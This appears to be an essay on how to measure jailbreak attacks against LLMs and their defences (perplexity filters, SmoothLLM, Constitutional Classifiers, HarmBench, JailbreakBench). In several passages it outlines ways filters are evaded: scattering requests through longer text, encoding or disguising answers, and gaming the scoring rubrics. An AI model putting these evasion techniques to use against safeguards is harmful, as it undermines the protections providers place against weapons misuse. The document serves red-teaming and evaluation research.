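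Neither a count of arithmetic operations nor the perplexity limit in Finnish depends on any provider's choice of defence, but both can still misrepresent real attackers. It is easier to find a condition that treats every model alike than one that also reflects what attackers do.

### A limit that began as a defence

The distinction between limits and defences looks weakest for perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters as a baseline defence two years before the N-gram threat model reached its final form, and Boreiko and colleagues call the conditions in their threat model "layers of defense". If they may treat this defence as a constraint, it isn't obvious why others shouldn't do the same with Llama Guard.

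One possible reason to include specific defences is realism. A perplexity filter is so simple, needs so little compute, and rejects so few ordinary English prompts that any provider could run it. In 2024, Boreiko and colleagues defended their threat model partly on these grounds. They found that even the best adapted attacks rarely exceeded a 40% success rate against safety-tuned models, and concluded that current models were less vulnerable in a realistic chat setting than people had believed.

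That conclusion didn't hold in the 2025 version, where a stronger adapted attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. The two figures can't be compared exactly because the test conditions differed, including the limit on computation in 2024. But the low rates of 2024 were clearly due as much to the attacks of the time as to the models. The title also changed, from *A Realistic Threat Model* to one that begins with *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model*. Interpretability is easier to defend than realism because it doesn't depend on which defences providers run or how good attacks have become.

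It is better to judge a condition, whatever its origin, by whether researchers can apply it to any model, see why a prompt passes or fails, check it without much computation and get the same result next year. The table applies these criteria to seven candidates.

| Candidate | Model-agnostic? | Transparent? | Cheap to check? | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram perplexity | Yes | Yes, anyone can look up the pair counts | Yes | Yes, with fixed counts, tokenizer and threshold |
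| Perplexity under the target model | No | No | No, each check runs the target | No, it changes with the model |
| System prompt | The wording is, its effect isn't | The wording is, its effect isn't | Yes | Only if researchers fix the text |
| Trained filter | Yes, unless it reads the target's internals | No | Yes for a small classifier, less so for a language model | Only if researchers freeze one version |
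| Erase-and-check | Yes, if its filter is | The procedure is, the filter's verdicts aren't | 21 filter runs for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, far more for scattered tokens | Only with a frozen filter |
| SmoothLLM | No | The procedure is, the model's answers aren't | No, each check takes several answers | No, and the result can differ between runs |
| Query limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a fixed number |

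N-gram perplexity meets all four criteria, but only with fixed counts, tokenizer and threshold. A frozen trained filter meets more of them than the argument for separation might suggest. A small classifier such as Prompt Guard can be model-agnostic and stable and need little compute. Its main failing is that its verdicts can't be traced the way a bigram score can be traced to a table of word pairs, though this is a matter of degree, since the bigram model also gets its numbers from data. A stronger reason to leave out an instruction filter, not listed in the table, is that it is meant to detect the same harmful intent that every jailbreak must keep.

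If a threat model included erase-and-check with a filter that recognised every plain harmful request, it would exclude every attack that adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens to an otherwise unchanged request. Such attacks would have a success rate of zero on every model, however well it was trained. This would be an excellent result for a provider that uses erase-and-check, but it would prevent researchers from finding out which models resist suffixes without it.

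SmoothLLM is the least suitable defence to include as a constraint. Robey and colleagues designed it to use the target model's own answers, so whether a prompt gets past it depends on the model being tested. The outcome is also random, so if a prompt gets through about half the time, researchers need roughly 385 runs to estimate its success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With ten copies per run, the model must generate 3,850 answers to test one prompt. Fixing the random draws would make the result repeatable but still dependent on the model.

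A rule that excludes every defence from the threat model is too strict, because it would exclude query limits, which clearly belong there. Providers use query limits to protect their systems, but such a limit also meets all four criteria. It restricts what the attacker may do, applies to every model in the same way and doesn't require a judgement about any text. It is more defensible to exclude defences that depend on the model, that nobody can inspect or easily check, or that try to recognise the attack itself.

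A query limit has little effect on an attacker who has the model's weights, since the attacker can do the whole search privately and send one finished prompt. But the limit is essential for testing random perturbation, because the attacker gets a new chance each time they resend a prompt. Researchers who test SmoothLLM therefore need to specify the number of attempts in the threat model and treat SmoothLLM itself as part of the system under test.

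## Testing a whole system, filters included

Attackers who don't have a model's weights send their prompts to the same system as other chatbot users: the model, its system prompt, any filters and the software that connects them. If the provider runs a good filter, the attack success rate for the bare model overstates the risk from the product. Someone deciding whether to release the product needs the attack success rate for the whole system.

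A system can also fail in ways that tests of its parts wouldn't reveal. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's Claude models behind filters and received a report of what seemed to be a completely successful jailbreak. It was caused by an error in the software connecting the parts, which sent users up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that a jailbroken model can help to defeat an output filter by encoding its answers. The failures of model and filter are then linked, so multiplying their separate failure rates can underestimate the system's failure rate.

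The bare model's rate is still the relevant one when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without filters.

### A rule for attackers or part of the target

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 harmful requests to a model without a filter. Adding a filter blocks 35 of the 40 successful prompts, so the attack's success rate falls from 40% to 5%. The attacker then adapts the attack to the filter, and the rate rises to 25%.

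All three figures are useful if researchers treat the filter as part of the target. The 40% measures how vulnerable the model is on its own. The 5% measures how vulnerable the whole system is to attackers who haven't studied the filter, and the 25% how vulnerable it is to those who have. The filter stops seven eighths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when attackers haven't studied it, and three eighths when they have.

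If researchers required every attack to pass the filter, they would report the 25% as the attack success rate against the model alone, although a provider that ran the model without the filter would face a rate of 40%.

A rule can also change the denominator of the success rate. Suppose that 10 of the 100 unadapted prompts pass the filter, including the five that work. The rate is 5% if the blocked prompts count as failures and 50% if they are excluded as invalid attacks.

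One objection to including filters was that providers keep changing them. This matters much less when the filter is part of the system being tested. If the provider repairs the filter, the old result describes an old version, as with other software tests.

### JailbreakBench and HarmBench

*JailbreakBench* treats defences as part of the target. Its public leaderboard names the defence in each entry, so Llama 2 with a perplexity filter appears separately from Llama 2 alone. The benchmark supplies standard code for five defences but doesn't standardise the attacks, because its designers expect good attacks to vary by defence.

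Attackers may use a suffix of any length and any level of access to the model. They may not alter the system prompt, write the start of the model's reply or use the benchmark's judge to develop an attack. The maintainers also flag any defence that makes a model refuse more than 90 of 100 harmless requests, which match the topics of the 100 harmful ones. This limit is lenient, although some of the harmless requests are borderline. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests without any added defence.

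The designers recommend adaptive attacks, but their own first tests of defences reused prompts they had prepared against undefended models. The table shows the results for PRS, the random-search attack, which in these tests added its suffix to a handwritten template.

| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 89% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 73% | 0% |
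| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 70% | 56% |

The two right-hand columns correspond to the 5% in the invented example. *JailbreakBench* acknowledges that such figures are only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve.

The perplexity filter still did poorly, whereas Boreiko and colleagues' windowed filter stopped the unadapted PRS completely. The difference may arise because the first filter averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, including the long template. Readers therefore can't interpret a result properly if the report mentions only "a perplexity filter".

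HarmBench distinguishes system-level defences, such as filters, which leave the model unchanged, from model-level defences, such as safety training. It classes system prompts as model-level, even though a provider can change them without retraining the model. Its procedure can test either a bare model or a model with an added defence, but Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on model-level defences when they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models.

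This choice let them compare the models' own resistance. They found that resistance differed greatly between model families but did not correlate with size within a family, and concluded that training matters far more than size. That pattern would have been much harder to see if each family had had its own filter.

HarmBench doesn't limit what an attacker may write, but it forbids tuning attacks or defences on its 410 test behaviours or on the classifier that scores the answers. An answer counts as a success if it is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if any code in it has errors. This separates whether a model complies from how capable it is, which is sensible for comparing safety training but can overstate how much the answers would help an attacker.

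Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could also change the success rate by up to 30% with the string-matching judges used in earlier work. HarmBench fixes this number at 512, while JailbreakBench defaults to 150, which is another reason not to compare rates across the two benchmarks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained mainly on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One filter checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

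The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to carry out something as complex as making a chemical weapon. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 0.6 chance of getting a detailed answer for each, which is the share of questions their most successful attacker got answered. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But assuming independence favours the defence, because a strategy that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

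About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part in attacking a prototype system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sought answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they learned which of their answers had succeeded and could then try once more. An answer succeeded if its score on a checklist of relevant details was at least half that of answers from a model without safety training. Usage logs and surveys suggest that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

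None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's. The best reports mostly came from exploiting the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to cover more of the checklist.

This was strong protection, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, so the company could not have released it in that form. An improved version with the same scope refused about 1.74%, but the attackers never got to study it.

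### Two results with the filters off

Sharma and colleagues also ran the same attacks with and without filters, once for the prototype and once for a later version that covered only chemical weapons.

| Version | Attack prompts | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | a sample of what the human attackers had sent | 14% | 0.5% |
| Later version | synthetic jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |

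For the prototype, the input filter alone reduced the rate from 14% to 2%, and the output filter accounted for the rest of the drop. This breakdown is useful for deciding whether a second filter is worth the extra computation.

The difference between 14% and 86% with the filters off is more surprising. The guarded models were different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap. The human attackers wrote their prompts to get past the filters, and often weakened the question in the process. Even a model with no safety training gave a successful answer to only about 16% of them. For the second test, Sharma and colleagues discarded every prompt that didn't work on such a model, which raised the success rate. They also accepted less detailed answers, which had to cover only a quarter of the relevant topics rather than earn half the checklist score.

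The 14% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people could jailbreak the bare model, because nobody in that test was trying to. The JailbreakBench results have the opposite bias, because the prompts were prepared against the bare model, which made the defences look better. The 0.5% is a share of individual prompts, including early and careless ones, so it doesn't measure the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

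The later version was much more practical. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak. In the automated test, no single transformation of the prompts had produced answers to all ten questions. Human attackers can evidently find strategies that a collection of synthetic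 prompts misses.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone planning real harm would have to try the answer to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness those users found. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how much harm an attacker could do with an answer and how long a jailbreak would last, not how strong the filters are.

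### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in these filters. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked the answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

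This improved protection but needed 50% more computation. The next system used a small filter on all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The final version replaced the small filter with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the probe's and the filter's scores.

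Attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table gives computation as a percentage of what the previous generation of filters used.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
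| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and the new one uses 3.5% of that extra computation, it adds about 0.8%. This is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

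Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop from the previous generation is only about a third, since the table gives that system's rate as 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38% came from a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.05% also includes everything the system flagged, some of which may really have been harmful.

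The evidence for stronger protection is also weaker than the rates suggest. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, one would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many queries, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12% if they occur independently. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some tests. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the choice of model mattered much, since earlier results suggested most of the protection comes from the filters.

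No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants had also failed to find one for the two-stage system, but experts outside the reward programme then found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore as much evidence about the particular attackers as about the system. In February 2026, the month after the paper appeared, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

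A successful jailbreak may still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A success rate that counts any attempt to comply, as HarmBench's does, would not reflect this loss.

The linear probe is also hard to classify as either part of the model or a filter. Researchers can switch it off and measure what changes, but it depends on one model's activations, so they can only evaluate it as part of a system.

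### Comparing systems with different defences

One way to compare whole systems is to give them all the same attackers and let each provider use whatever defences it likes. FAR.AI, a research organisation, did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get each model to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This approach drops the assumption, made in the argument for leaving defences out, that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every model.

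The cost of jailbreaking the systems differed by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so that figure is only a lower limit on their cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to break. A customer or regulator can use this ranking without knowing how any of the filters work, but a developer can't tell from it whether its model or its filters need improvement.

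AISI often measures effort too. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to get two models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A success rate would hide most of this difference, because AISI could jailbreak both models given enough time.

Protection can also vary greatly within one system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher who tests safeguards describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have invested most in protecting against misuse in a narrow set of dangerous topics, so an average over all topics would describe neither case well. Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers on weapons and not on fraud or harassment,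 so the results may not hold for those other topics.

### What a report needs to state

Readers of a result about a system need to know exactly what was running: the model version, the system prompt, each filter and its threshold, and the settings of any random perturbation. A provider may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but it can at least give each configuration a name and a date, and say which safeguards it switched off for a test.

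Tests with safeguards on and off should use the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Researchers should adapt the attack separately to each configuration, since prompts prepared against one can make the other look stronger than it is. Running one fixed set of prompts through both is still useful for finding which component stops them, provided the report says where the prompts came from. It also helps to record how many prompts get past the filter separately from how many succeed, as Wang and colleagues do.

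Alongside the success rate, the report should state what the attacker knew about the defences, what feedback they got on failed attempts, how much time and money they spent, and whether the provider could ban accounts or repair the filter during the test. It should also define success, name the kinds of request it covers, and give the number of successes and attempts, since one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is easier to judge than a rate of 0.005 per thousand.

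A low attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary requests that the system refused, which was 44% for the prototype. That share should be reported with the kind of traffic it was measured on and whether it counts conversations or single queries, since the two aren't interchangeable. The added delay and computation also matter to a provider.

In the invented example, a complete report would give attack success rates of 40% with the filter off and 25% with it on, after adapting the attack to each configuration with the same number of attempts. It could add the 5% rate for attackers who don't know about the filter. If the researchers had required attacks to pass the filter, they would need to say so next to the 25%, and to give the 40% for providers that don't run it.
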